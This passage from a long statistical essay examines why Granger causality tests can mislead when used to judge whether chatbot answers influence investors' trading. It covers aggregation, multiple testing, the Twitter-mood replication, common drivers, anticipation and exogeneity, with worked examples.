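If a chatbot's answers affect trading, they probably do so within hours or days. A month has about 21 trading days, so if investors act one trading day after reading an answer, about 20/21 of the effect occurs in the same month as the answers. Monthly data would show the effect almost entirely as a same-month correlation, which Granger's test leaves out. The advertising study by Ashley and colleagues had this problem with quarterly data.

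Adding up data over time can also create apparent feedback. Suppose each day's value of A is 0.8 times the previous day's plus a random shock, and J copies the previous day's A, so influence runs only from A to J. The table shows how much each series lowers the squared error in a one-lag forecast of the other, with daily values and with totals for each five-day trading week.

| Data | A added to forecast of J | J added to forecast of A |
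|---|---|---|
| Daily values | −100% | 0% |
| Weekly totals | −38% | −12% |

The second column changes because the weekly total of J leaves out this Friday's A and includes last Friday's. Comparing the weekly totals of A and J therefore shows whether A ended the week higher than it ended the week before, which helps to forecast next week's A. With 100 weeks of data, the test from J to A would typically give an F of about 13 and a p-value below 0.001. The analyst would report that trading and answers drive each other, even though trading had no effect on the answers.

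Shorter intervals avoid this but need more lags. To find an effect that takes two weeks, an analyst would need ten lags of daily data, or 60 lags of the 65-minute periods in the Yahoo Finance study.

### Smoothed series

Some published usage data are averages over several months. Consecutive three-month trailing averages share two of their three months, so their correlation is about 0.67 even if the monthly figures are unrelated. A 27-month record contains only nine such averages with no months in common.

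Smoothing A alone mainly blurs the lags. Smoothing J too makes the regression errors overlap, and including one or two lags of J does not remove the overlap. A chance match between A and J then persists for several months, and the F-test counts it as several pieces of evidence. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) reports simulations in which filtering two series, a more general form of smoothing, made the usual Granger tests give more false positives. A longer record reduces the problem, but a few years of monthly figures would be far too short. It is better to ask the data's owner for the unsmoothed numbers.

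### How much a short record can detect

With two lags of A under test, the p-value formula for the F-test shows how large an improvement a record of a given length requires. If A lowers the squared error by a fraction r, then RSS_u = (1 − r) × RSS_r, and

F = (r / (1 − r)) × (T − k) / 2

p = (1 − r)^((T − k) / 2)

Setting p to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(2 / (T − k))

With OpenAI's 25 usable months and five fitted values, T − k is 20, so r = 1 − 0.05^0.1 ≈ 0.26, which is where the 26% figure comes from, and F ≈ 3.49. With 250 days, T − k is 245, r ≈ 0.024 and F ≈ 3.03.

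The last column of the next table gives the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Here the effect is a signal that would lower the squared error by 4% in an infinitely long record, and the errors are normally distributed.

| Usable periods | Fall in squared error needed for p = 0.05 | Chance of detecting the 4% signal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 12% |
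| 50 | 12% | 22% |
| 100 | 6% | 42% |
| 250 | 2.4% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | Over 99% |

With 25 months of data, the test would miss this signal seven times out of eight, so a null result would mean very little. A positive result would exaggerate the signal, which could pass only if luck made it look more than six times as useful as it is. If researchers publish only positive results, readers will think that weak signals are strong.

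Reserving part of a short record for out-of-sample forecasts leaves even less data for fitting the model. Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, propose cross-sample validation as a compromise, which lets parts of the record serve for both fitting and testing. This uses the data more efficiently, but it doesn't add observations to a 25-month record.

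### Twitter mood and the Dow Jones

A well-known claim about online mood and share prices rests on about eight months of data. In *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) collected 9.9 million tweets from 2008 and kept those in which people described their feelings with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". They turned these into seven daily series, one measuring positive against negative mood and six measuring how calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy people seemed.

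The researchers tested whether each of the seven series Granger-caused daily changes in the Dow Jones index between 28 February and 3 November 2008, using one to seven lags, for a total of 49 tests. Four tests had p-values below 0.05, the lowest being 0.013. All four were for calmness, with two to five lags.

If all seven series were useless and the 49 tests were independent, two or three would be expected to pass, and the probability of at least one passing would be

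1 − 0.95^49 ≈ 0.92

These tests are not independent, because a regression with three lags contains the same first two lags as a regression with two. If the seven tests of each series always gave the same result, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The true figure is between 30% and 92%. For the same reason, the four results for calmness are closer to one finding than to four.

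A Bonferroni correction for 49 tests lowers the threshold to 0.001, and a correction for only seven lowers it to 0.007. The p-value of 0.013 would fail both. Bollen and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.009 for calmness between August and October, but that covers only part of the original period, and they discuss it after plotting both series.

The study became famous for a different result, in which a neural network used the past three days of Dow Jones values and calmness scores to predict whether the index would rise or fall. It was right on 13 of 15 trading days in December 2008 (86.7%). Coin tosses would do at least that well only 0.37% of the time. But the same network without any tweets was right on 11 of the 15 days, so adding calmness produced two more correct predictions. Calmness alone was also the best of the seven mood combinations that the researchers tried, and three of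 the others did worse than the network without tweets.

Bollen and colleagues write that they tested for predictive information, not "actual causation", and that their results do not reveal any mechanism.

### The failed replication

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce the calmness result. They bought tweets from Twitter that contained the same phrases, and got about 90% of the original data because users had deleted the rest. The original mood-scoring program was proprietary and its creators gave them no meaningful help, so they built two measures of calmness themselves. They concentrated on one that counts calm and anxious words because its graph looked most like the published one.

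Lachanski and Pav also added earlier tweets, going back to 19 July 2007. They could go no further because some earlier days had no usable tweets. Bollen and colleagues had started their analysis in late February 2008 without explaining why they left out the tweets before that. The reason may have been innocent, since few people used Twitter in 2007. The table compares the p-values. Those for the replication are the lowest that Lachanski and Pav got from several ways of handling weekends, which favours finding an effect.

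| Lags | Original calmness series, from February 2008 | Word-count series, from February 2008 | Word-count series, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

With the original dates, the word-count series passed the test once at the 5% level. With the longer record, it never passed, even at the 10% level, although a real and steady effect should usually be easier to detect with more data. The multipliers in the five-lag model also alternated in sign, so calmness seemed to predict a rise after one day, a fall after two and a rise after three.

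Lachanski and Pav estimated 1,155 models in this part of their work. The AIC selected the same number of lags, starting date and treatment of weekends as in the model with the lowest p-value, but the BIC selected a different combination. Bruns and Stern warn about this pattern. An analyst who reported only the model with the lowest p-value could truthfully say that a standard criterion had selected it.

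Adding calmness barely improved predictions on new data. A linear model fitted to the longer record correctly predicted the direction of the Dow Jones on 24 of 40 trading days in November and December 2008 without calmness, and on 25 with it. The same linear model fitted to the original dates was right on 24 days with or without calmness.

The original study may also have let future information into its mood series. To put the series on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues subtracted an average over several days before and after each date. Lachanski and Pav show that this can create a correlation between today's adjusted mood and tomorrow's market even when mood only reflects the same day's market and predicts nothing. If the market rises tomorrow, tomorrow's mood rises too, which raises the average subtracted from today's mood and so lowers today's adjusted mood. With a window of four days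 on each side, the correlation can reach about −0.11. It isn't clear whether the original Granger tests used the adjusted series, and the adjustment did not make the word-count series significant in the replication.

The replication cannot prove that the original calmness series was useless, because the two scoring methods differed. But the timing of the original result is also a reason to doubt it. The original tests showed no detectable effect with one lag and an apparent effect with two to five. According to Lachanski and Pav, though, earlier research had found that changes in collective mood affect markets at once and usually fade within 24 hours.

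A hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and raised millions of dollars to trade on Twitter mood. It closed within a year, and its assets sold at auction for about £120,000. The closure is weak evidence by itself, because funds close for many reasons. But the fund would have had little reason to close if the 86.7% accuracy had lasted. Pav calculated that, with that accuracy, its Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its variability) could have been more than 8, far beyond any published strategy of this kind.

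### Thousands of pairs

The number of tests grows quickly when researchers compare many series. *What We Read, What We Search* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2018) measured how much attention the news media and the public in each of 193 countries paid to each of the other countries. It used the number of news articles for media attention and Google searches for public attention, every day for about 13 months. This gives 193 × 192 = 37,056 ordered pairs of countries, such as France and Japan for French attention to Japan.

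| Result at the 5% level | Pairs |
|---|---|
| News Granger-causes searches only | 2,594 |
| Searches Granger-cause news only | 5,817 |
| Both | 6,698 |

News Granger-caused searches in 9,292 of the 37,056 pairs, and searches Granger-caused news in 12,515. If every pair were unrelated, testing each pair once at the 5% level would produce about 1,853 false findings in each direction. But Kwak and colleagues tested every lag from 1 to 14 days and kept the strongest result. With 14 independent tests, that number would rise to about 19,000 (51% of pairs). The real tests overlap heavily, so the expected number is much lower than 19,000 but well above 1,853. If the 14 tests were equivalent to three or four independent ones, it would be between about 5,300 and 6,900.

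On that assumption, the totals still exceed chance, but by much less than they exceed 1,853. The study does not mention any correction for the number of tests, so it is a poor guide to which pairs have a real link.

More than twice as many pairs have findings in both directions as the 3,100 or so expected if the two directions were independent. Journalists and readers may be responding to one another, or both may be reacting within hours to the same event. Daily totals can also make a fast one-way response look like feedback, as the weekly totals did in the example of A and J.

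Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Risk Manager*, used a language model to sort through the results of a search like this. They studied 554 economic questions on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events and a contract's price reflects the probability traders give the event. In each 60-day period, they tested whether one market's price Granger-caused another's, in both directions and with one to five lags, and kept the strongest result for each pair. At ten tests per pair, 100 markets active at once would produce 4,950 pairs and 49,500 tests.

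The researchers took the 100 pairs with the lowest p-values and asked GPT-5-nano whether a plausible economic mechanism linked the two events in each. They then simulated trades over the next 30 days, using either the 20 pairs with the lowest p-values or the 20 that the model ranked highest. Trades on the model's pairs made money 54.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% for pairs chosen by p-value alone, and the average loss on a losing trade was $347 instead of $649.

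A win rate of 51.4% is about what we would expect if most of the selected links were flukes. Filtering by plausibility is reasonable, because a link with a known mechanism is more likely to last. However, the published averages and total profits imply only about 72 trades for the first method and 66 for the second, so the rise in the win rate could easily be luck. GPT-5-nano's training data may also have included the outcomes of some of the events. For trades made after the training data ended, the win rates were almost equal, at 61.8% and 62.1%, although the average loss was still 40% smaller with the model's ranking.

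This kind of filter would be less useful for claims about AI influence. A popular chatbot could plausibly affect what people buy, believe or vote for, so almost any result of that kind would pass.

### Corrections and preregistration

In the country study, even the low figure of 1,853 chance findings would be a fifth of the 9,292 cases in which news Granger-caused searches. Researchers can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings. To limit it to 5%, they sort the p-values from the m tests from lowest to highest and compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. They then find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and treat that result and all those before it as significant.

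Suppose an analyst tests whether a chatbot's answers about ten companies forecast trading in their shares, and the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.024, 0.040, 0.12, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.83. Six pass at the 0.05 level without a correction. Five pass under Benjamini-Hochberg, where the threshold is 0.005 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.005 for each one after it. Two pass under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.005 for every test.

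Bonferroni, the correction used in the Yahoo Finance study, limits the chance of even one false finding, so it suits an analyst who wants to announce that a chatbot's answers forecast trading in a particular company. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for finding promising companies to test again on new data, if the analyst can tolerate a few mistakes in the list. Its basic form assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The choice makes no difference for the Twitter moods, because the four lowest p-values (0.013 to 0.036) are far above their Benjamini-Hochberg limits of 0.001 to 0.004.

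Both corrections require a full count of the tests. A reader can correct for the 49 p-values that Bollen and colleagues published, but not for any other starting dates or versions of the mood program that they may have tried. Researchers can undercount their tests without meaning to mislead anyone, because they may adjust a program until the results look sensible and not think of each adjustment as a test.

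Researchers can avoid the problem of repeated tests by preregistering, which means publishing their plan before they see the data. For the bus company, the plan might define A as the average lean of the answers to a fixed set of daily questions and J as the balance of small investors' trading. It would also specify two lags, the news index to include, the start and end dates of the record, and what to do if the operator released a new model during that period. With only one test, a threshold of 0.05 would keep the false positive rate at 5%.

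A preregistered test can still mistake a common driver for influence, and preregistration doesn't fix a poorly designed plan. The test also requires new data, which take time to collect. A researcher who wrote a plan today for OpenAI's monthly figures would have to wait until about the end of 2028 for another 25 usable months, and would then have a 12% chance of detecting the 4% signal.

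## Common causes and anticipation

Premise 4 of the argument for influence is that neither a common driver nor anticipation explains why A moves first. Choosing the right lags and correcting for repeated tests cannot establish this premise. The false newspaper report was a common driver, and investors who ask about shares they already plan to buy are an example of anticipation.

### News that reaches the chatbot first

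Suppose that each day's news about the bus company, N, is white noise, meaning that its value on one day is unrelated to its value on any other. The chatbot's answers reflect the news on the same day, and investors act on it a day later:

A(t) = N(t) + e(t)

J(t) = N(t−1) + v(t)

Here e and v stand for everything else that affects the answers and the trading, respectively. They are also white noise, unrelated to N or to each other, and all three have a variance of 1. Investors ignore the chatbot, so different answers would not have changed J.

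J has a variance of 2, half from the news and half from v. Its own past doesn't help to forecast it, because each day's trading depends on a different day's news. The error variance without A is therefore also 2. Yesterday's A is an equal mixture of yesterday's news and noise, and the best forecast of today's J is half of yesterday's A. The error is 0.5N(t−1) − 0.5e(t−1) + v(t), which has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

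A therefore lowers the error variance by 25%. With 250 days and two lags of each series, this would typically give an F of about 41 and a p-value below one in a trillion. In the reverse test, past values of J would not help predict A, because today's A depends on today's news and past values of J reflect the news only up to the day before yesterday. This one-way result arises only because the news reaches the chatbot first, but analysts may find it reassuring because it suggests that the chatbot isn't just reacting to trading.

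A longer record would not reveal the mistake. Consider a second version, in which investors do follow the chatbot:

J(t) = 0.5 × A(t−1) + w(t)

In the second version, A is white noise with a variance of 2 and w is unrelated white noise with a variance of 1.5. The variances of A and J, and the correlations between them at every lag, are the same as in the first version. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two versions produce statistically identical records, so no test that uses only A and J can distinguish them. Yet raising the average lean of the answers would increase the next day's buying in the second version and have no effect on it in the first.

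*Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components* proposes including a hidden series, such as unrecorded news, in the model. Because of pairs like the one above, any such method needs further assumptions about the hidden series or the noise, and those assumptions may be as hard to defend as premise 4.

### Imperfect measures of the news

Adding N to both regressions would remove the false finding. Yesterday's N would lower the error variance to 1, all of it due to v, and A would not lower it further. But nobody has a record of N. A real news index misses some outlets and scores some stories wrongly.

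Suppose the index equals N plus noise of its own, also with a variance of 1. The index alone lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5, just as A did. Adding A lowers it further, to 1.33. A still improves the forecast because it contains information about the news that the index lacks, so the average of the two measures the news more accurately than either does alone.

In general, if the noise in the index has variance s, adding A lowers the error variance by

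s² / ((1 + s)(1 + 2s))

The table shows what happens as the index improves. The last two columns give the chance that A passes Granger's test at the 5% level, with two lags of each series.

| Correlation of index with N | Error variance without A | Error variance with A | Multiplier on A | Passes, 250 days | Passes, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No index | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
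| 0.71 (s = 1) | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.89 (s = 0.25) | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.17 | About 65% | Over 99% |
| 0.95 (s = 0.1) | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.08 | About 20% | About 65% |
| 1 (s = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

Few news indexes are likely to have a correlation of 0.95 with everything investors learn about a company. Controlling for one that did would still leave a false finding in about two of every three 1,000-day records. Controlling for the news is worthwhile because it can greatly reduce the false effect, but a result that remains significant after an imperfect control is not enough to establish influence.

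A chatbot whose answers follow the news closely is especially likely to pass the test. If e were zero, so that the answers reflected the news perfectly, adding A to the index with s = 1 would lower the error variance from 1.5 to 1. A model update that improved the chatbot's web searches could therefore make the chatbot seem more influential without changing anyone's mind.

The effect of noise depends on which series it is in, as well as on its size. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2017), in *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling*, prove that noise in the candidate cause alone cannot create Granger causality where there was none. OpenAI adds random noise to its usage statistics, which could therefore weaken a real finding but not produce a false one. Noise in the series being forecast, or in the other series used with it, generally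 creates false findings unless those series are unrelated to the candidate cause. Anderson and colleagues also prove that a small amount of noise causes only a small distortion.

A noisy measure of J can make a chatbot that only reflects its users' opinions look like one that shapes them. Suppose a chatbot has no influence on investors, whose true balance of opinion has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with its value the day before. The analyst can measure this balance only with a small daily poll, whose sampling error also has a variance of 1. The questions investors ask the chatbot reflect their opinions that day, so A is the true balance plus noise with a variance of 1.

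If the analyst knew the true balance, A would not improve the forecast. But the poll's past is an unreliable guide to what people thought yesterday, and A provides a second measure of it. With long histories of both series, A lowers the error variance in forecasts of the poll from 1.60 to 1.52. This fall of about 5% is slightly larger than the one in the example that gave a p-value of 0.007.

### Plans and expectations

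The answers may reflect purchases that investors have already planned, rather than news. In the common-driver example, N(t) could be the purchases that investors decide on day t to make the next day, with some of them asking the chatbot about the company before they buy. The equations and the forecast errors stay the same, so A still Granger-causes J.

Anticipation is harder to control for than common causes such as news, because analysts have no database of people's plans. They can improve a news index by adding newspapers, but even a perfect record of the news is only a noisy measure of what people intend to do about it. Some anticipation follows a public calendar, as with tax questions just before the filing deadline, and analysts can add variables for those dates. But a decision to sell shares to pay for a wedding leaves no public trace until the sale.

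A fixed set of daily questions keeps users' plans out of A, but A can still reflect what the people whose writing the chatbot reads anticipate. If analysts expect strong demand for the shares and publish their reasons, the chatbot's answers may turn favourable before the buying begins.

Economists know this difficulty from the stock market, where prices respond to what investors expect. Hamilton, in *Time Series Analysis*, a graduate textbook, gives a case in which Granger causality runs in the opposite direction to real causation. Investors set the price of a share, P, equal to the value today of the dividends they expect, discounted at a constant rate r:

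P(t) = expected value at time t of D(t+1)/(1+r) + D(t+2)/(1+r)² + …

The dividend, D, has an average of d and changes with two unrelated white-noise series, u and z:

D(t) = d + u(t) + δ × u(t−1) + z(t)

Investors see u(t) when it occurs and know that it will also affect the next dividend, by δ × u(t). They can't predict anything beyond that, so they expect every later dividend to be d. The discounted value of a constant dividend d is d/r, which gives

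P(t) = d/r + δ × u(t)/(1+r)

The price therefore changes only in response to u(t), which is new in every period. Neither past prices nor past dividends help to forecast it. Yet the price reveals what investors have learned about the next dividend. Solving the price equation for δ × u(t−1) and putting the result into the dividend equation gives

D(t) = (1+r) × P(t−1) − d/r + u(t) + z(t)

With an average dividend of 5 and a discount rate of 5% a year, the share normally costs 100. If investors learn of news that will add 2.1 to next year's dividend, the price rises to 102, and the last formula forecasts a dividend of 1.05 × 102 − 100 = 7.1. When δ is 1 and u and z both have a variance of 1, a forecast from past dividends alone has an error variance of about 2.62. Adding the previous year's price to the forecast lowers this to 2, a fall of 24%.

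Share prices Granger-cause dividends in this model, but not the reverse. Yet only expected dividends determine the price, and the price has no effect on what the company pays, so bidding up the shares wouldn't raise dividends.

Few people would make that mistake about dividends, because it is hard to see how a share price could directly cause one. The mistake is easier to make about a chatbot, because the conclusion sounds plausible. If thousands of people ask hopeful questions about the bus company before they buy its shares, A reflects their expectations, much as a share price reflects investors' expectations of dividends. A may then forecast both J and the company's earnings, O, without affecting either.

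### When the causal reading is valid

There are conditions under which Granger causality does imply causation. White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, start from an equation for how J actually comes about:

J(t) = f(past J, past A, recorded controls, unrecorded factors)

A is a structural cause of J if changing A's past, while keeping everything else in the brackets the same, would change J. This condition is similar to the definition of influence, which compares different answers.

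The condition that links the two ideas is conditional exogeneity. Roughly, it requires that once the analyst takes account of J's past and the recorded controls, A is unrelated to the unrecorded factors that affect J. White and Lu prove that if this holds, A Granger-causes J if and only if A is a structural cause of J. They also prove that if A is not a structural cause, conditional exogeneity holds exactly when A does not Granger-cause J. Together, these results cover four cases:

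| | A Granger-causes J | A does not Granger-cause J |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional exogeneity holds | A affects J | A does not affect J |
| Conditional exogeneity fails | A may or may not affect J | A affects J, but unrecorded factors hide it |

A positive Granger test therefore means that A affects J, that exogeneity fails, or both. In the common-driver example, A is plainly related to the unrecorded factor, N. This example falls in the lower-left cell, where even a tiny p-value cannot establish whether A affects J.

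White and Lu propose tests of both exogeneity and Granger causality, and use them to study oil and petrol prices, monetary policy and industrial production, and share returns and economic announcements. Exogeneity is easier to argue for with an official statistic released on a fixed date than with AI answers that people request because of what they are about to do. *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (White and Pettenuzzo, 2010) applies the same framework to policy, again provided that suitable exogeneity restrictions hold.

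*Graphical Gaussian modelling of multivariate time series with latent variables* (Eichler, 2010) approaches the problem with graphs that show each series as a point and the relations between series as lines. An arrow from A to J can be read as A causing J if no unrecorded series affects both. If such a series may exist, the graph has to allow for it, and several causal explanations may fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also uses graphs to represent causes, and he defines an effect by what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) shows that Pearl's concept and Granger's are closely related because both connect to the same notion of direct causation, although some researchers have argued that Granger's belongs to a different category.

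The disagreement about AI influence is thus mainly about the data. Exogeneity is very hard to defend for usage-weighted signals because people decide what to ask, and their reasons for asking are often also their reasons for buying or voting. To defend it, an analyst would have to record those reasons well enough that any remaining variation in use was unrelated to what people were going to do anyway.

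The condition is more realistic for the content of answers to fixed questions. A chatbot's operator can log the model version and the exact pages retrieved before each answer. Together, these determine the answer, except for randomness in how the model generates text. An analyst who fully controlled for both would not need to know what investors had read, because news could not affect the answers in any other way.

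The drawback is that very little variation would remain. On Tuesday in the original example, the chatbot gave 3,000 answers with an average lean of 0.5. Even if all the differences between those answers were random, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.012, far less than the 0.4 it rose that day. Such small random changes would almost certainly have no detectable effect on trading. An experiment solves this by deliberately making the random differences large.

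### Social media indexes with the news removed

Researchers can try to remove the news from the signal first, instead of adding it to the regression. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025), who also wrote *The Social Signal*, did this in a later study of the whole US market, *Market Signals from Social Media*. They started with the 1,500 companies discussed most on StockTwits and built daily indexes of sentiment and attention for 2013 to 2021 from posts on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha.

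For each platform, they first regressed daily sentiment about each company on markers for news coverage, regulatory filings and earnings announcements on that day and the seven days before. They also included the company's average sentiment in the previous calendar year, which removes slow-changing differences between companies but not the influence of yesterday's sentiment on today's. They then averaged the unexplained part of sentiment across companies, giving larger ones more weight, and combined the three platforms into a sentiment index. They built the attention index in the same way from the number of posts.

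The researchers then related the indexes to the S&P 500 on 2,267 trading days, controlling for earlier returns, volatility and the time of year. When sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the market's return was 0.52 percentage points higher that day, 0.11 points lower the next day, and 0.27 points lower over the following 19 trading days. When attention was one standard deviation higher, returns were about 0.10 points lower that day and 0.07 points lower the next.

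They also estimated a system of four regressions with ten daily lags each of sentiment, attention, returns and trading volume. Sentiment rose for a day or two after an unexpectedly high return, while attention rose after unusually heavy trading in S&P 500 companies. In a separate regression, when the return was one percentage point higher, sentiment was 0.14 standard deviations higher the next day. Sentiment therefore follows market movements as well as preceding them, as one would expect if investors become too cheerful after a rise.

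The forecasts appear to be real. Cookson and colleagues simulated a trading strategy that used only information available at the time and re-estimated its formula every month. It earned an average of 4.6% a year more than a safe investment, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, and about two-thirds of that return remained after they accounted for standard market factors. This is much stronger evidence that the indexes contain useful information than an in-sample p-value is.

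It is harder to say how much of the news the first step removed. News and the previous year's average together explained only 3% to 11% of the variation in companies' daily sentiment, depending on the platform. They explained more of the variation in attention, from 8% on StockTwits to 46% on Twitter. The researchers report similar results without this step. A one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment came before a next-day return that was 0.114 percentage points lower when measured from the raw posts, and 0.106 points lower when measured with the adjusted index.

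The forecasts may have little to do with company news, or the markers may measure the news so poorly that removing them changes little. Removing company news also leaves in events that affect the whole market, such as a surprise change in interest rates. Averaging over hundreds of companies makes those events more prominent, because effects specific to individual companies tend to cancel out. That suits a study of market-wide mood, but a study of AI influence would need to remove the market-wide news too.

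The researchers partly addressed this by adding other daily series to their main regressions, including coverage of the economy in two newspapers, searches on Google and Bloomberg, and the tone of company news. The main results held. Together, these series and a Twitter measure of economic uncertainty explained only 2.8% of the variation in the sentiment index and 18.2% in the attention index. Cookson and colleagues infer that their indexes contain information the other measures lack. That is probably true, but this information could still include news.

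The common-driver example shows that weak controls can leave a spurious result in place. The index with s = 1 explains 25% of the variation in A, compared with 2.8% here. If the analyst removed that index from A and tested the remainder, the multiplier would still be 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the original A. The remainder would lower the error variance in forecasts of J from 2 to 1.83, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

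### Narrowing the alternatives

Defenders of the causal reading can fairly reply that researchers learn a good deal from observational studies even though none has perfect controls. A better control for the news quickly shrinks the false effect. When s is small, halving the noise in the index cuts the false improvement to roughly a quarter.

Averaging many imperfect indexes can achieve this. If their errors are independent, averaging ten indexes with s = 1 gives s = 0.1 and lowers the false multiplier from 0.33 to 0.08. Indexes built from the same newswire would probably share many of their errors, in which case the tenth would add little. It would be better to combine sources with different gaps, such as newspapers, company filings, investors' posts and web searches.

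With hundreds of possible controls and only 250 days, an ordinary regression would fit mostly noise. High-dimensional methods such as the lasso penalise large multipliers, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the series that help the forecast most. The analyst should run the selection twice, once for series that predict J and once for series that predict A, and include every series selected in either run. Otherwise the lasso may drop a news series that affects A strongly and J only slightly, and its effect will appear to come from the chatbot. These methods cannot control for a plan that nobody recorded.

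A large effect is also harder to explain by a common driver than a small one. If A and J are white noise and the chatbot has no influence, a common driver lowers the error variance by the share of A that it explains multiplied by the share of J that it explains. In the example, N explained half of each, so the error variance fell by 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A driver that explained only a fifth of each series would produce a fall of 4%, and ordinary business news could easily explain that much. A fall of 50% would require a driver that explained at least half of both. A careful analyst would be much less likely to miss such a driver, so a large effect that survives good controls is respectable evidence of influence.

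A plausible mechanism helps most when it makes a prediction that the alternatives don't. If the chatbot influences trading, A should forecast the trades of its users better than those of similar investors who don't use it. If both groups are responding to the same news, A should forecast their trades about equally well. Such checks can count against influence, as when AI sentiment matched short sellers' trades before ChatGPT's launch, when they couldn't have been using it. Comparing users with non-users is less useful for ruling out anticipation, because people who are planning to trade may be more likely to use the chatbot.

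The chatbot's own mistakes would provide a stronger check. Suppose it wrongly tells users for a week that the bus company has lost its largest customer, and no newspaper, filing or post contains the same claim. The mistake is part of e, the variation in the answers that is unrelated to the news. e forecasts J in the version where investors follow the chatbot, but not in the common-driver example. If users sold shares after reading the false claim and other investors did not, the difference would be hard to explain by the news or an existing plan.

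## Influence that the test does not detect

If the chatbot's operator ran Granger's test on its own logs and got a p-value of 0.6, it could not conclude that the answers don't influence investors, even if it had controlled perfectly for the news. The test can easily miss a real effect when the record is short, and it would miss some kinds of influence however long the record was.

### A lean that never changes

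In the flat-line example, the chatbot gives the same mildly favourable answers about the bus company every day. Suppose J actually follows

J(t) = 0.01 + 0.3 × J(t−1) + 0.14 × A(t−1) + error

and the average lean, A, is always 0.5. The term for A is then always 0.07, and J averages 0.08 / 0.7 ≈ 0.11. With a neutral chatbot it would average 0.01 / 0.7 ≈ 0.01. The chatbot therefore adds 0.1 to the balance of small investors' trading, every day. But the analyst's regression without A gives

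forecast of J = 0.08 + 0.3 × J(t−1)

and nothing marks 0.07 of that 0.08 as the chatbot's work. Adding A can't improve the forecast, because a column that always contains 0.5 gives the regression nothing that the constant doesn't already supply.

Real answers vary a little. Including A lowers the squared error by about 0.03% if the average lean moves only by chance, with the standard deviation of 0.012 calculated earlier for 3,000 answers, and the errors in J have a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst would need nearly 150 years of trading days to have the same 83% chance of detecting this effect that 250 days gave for a 4% signal.

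This problem also arises in studies of government policy. In *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, Buiter (1984) points out that a policy such as public spending may fail to Granger-cause economic activity even when changing the fixed part of the policy rule would change the average level of activity.

There is some evidence that AI systems have steady leans. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, analysed daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, from 17 February to 24 November 2026. An automated system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for the calls. The table shows how often their calls were Buys. "After a fall" means that the Nasdaq-100 share index had fallen over roughly the previous month.

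| Model | Buy or Sell calls | Buys, whole record | Buys, calm markets | Buys, after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini | 685 | 92% | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 73% | 82% | 68% |

If a Buy counts as +1 and a Sell as −1, Claude's average lean fell only from about 1.00 to 0.96 when the market had been falling. A Granger test on that signal would have almost no variation to use. DeepSeek's lean fell from 0.64 to 0.36, which gives a test more variation.

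All three models made a call on the same company on the same day 189 times. All three calls were Buy in 97.0% of the cases in calm markets and 95.6% of the cases after a fall. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.96. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03 independent models, by the formula Zhang uses. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

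The unanimity figures probably overstate how alike the models are. They leave out Holds, and Claude made a Buy or Sell call on only about a quarter of the company-days, so its less favourable assessments may have led to no call. Because the three models rarely disagreed when they all made a call, most of DeepSeek's 205 Sells must also have come when Claude or Gemini made none. The correlation between the models' errors adds little to the unanimity figures, because models that all issue a Buy are bound to be right or wrong together.

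The record measures the models' lean but doesn't show whether any investor saw or followed such advice. If many followed it, the result could be steady extra demand for technology shares, which the constant term would absorb.

### Effects that are over within a day

People may ask the chatbot about the bus company in the morning and trade in the afternoon. With daily data,

J(t) = b × A(t) + v(t)

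If A and v are white noise, yesterday's A is uncorrelated with today's A and with today's J, so the test does not detect A's influence on J, however large b is. With b = 1 and equal variances for A and v, the answers account for half the variation in trading, and the same-day correlation between A and J is 0.71.

The test misses less of this influence when A depends partly on its own past, as *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) explains for two series. Yesterday's answers then help to predict today's answers, which affect today's trading. The next table keeps b = 1 and gives A and v a variance of 1 each, but each day's A now resembles the previous day's. The forecasts without A use the whole past of J.

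| Correlation of A with the day before | Error variance without A | Error variance with A | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 6% |
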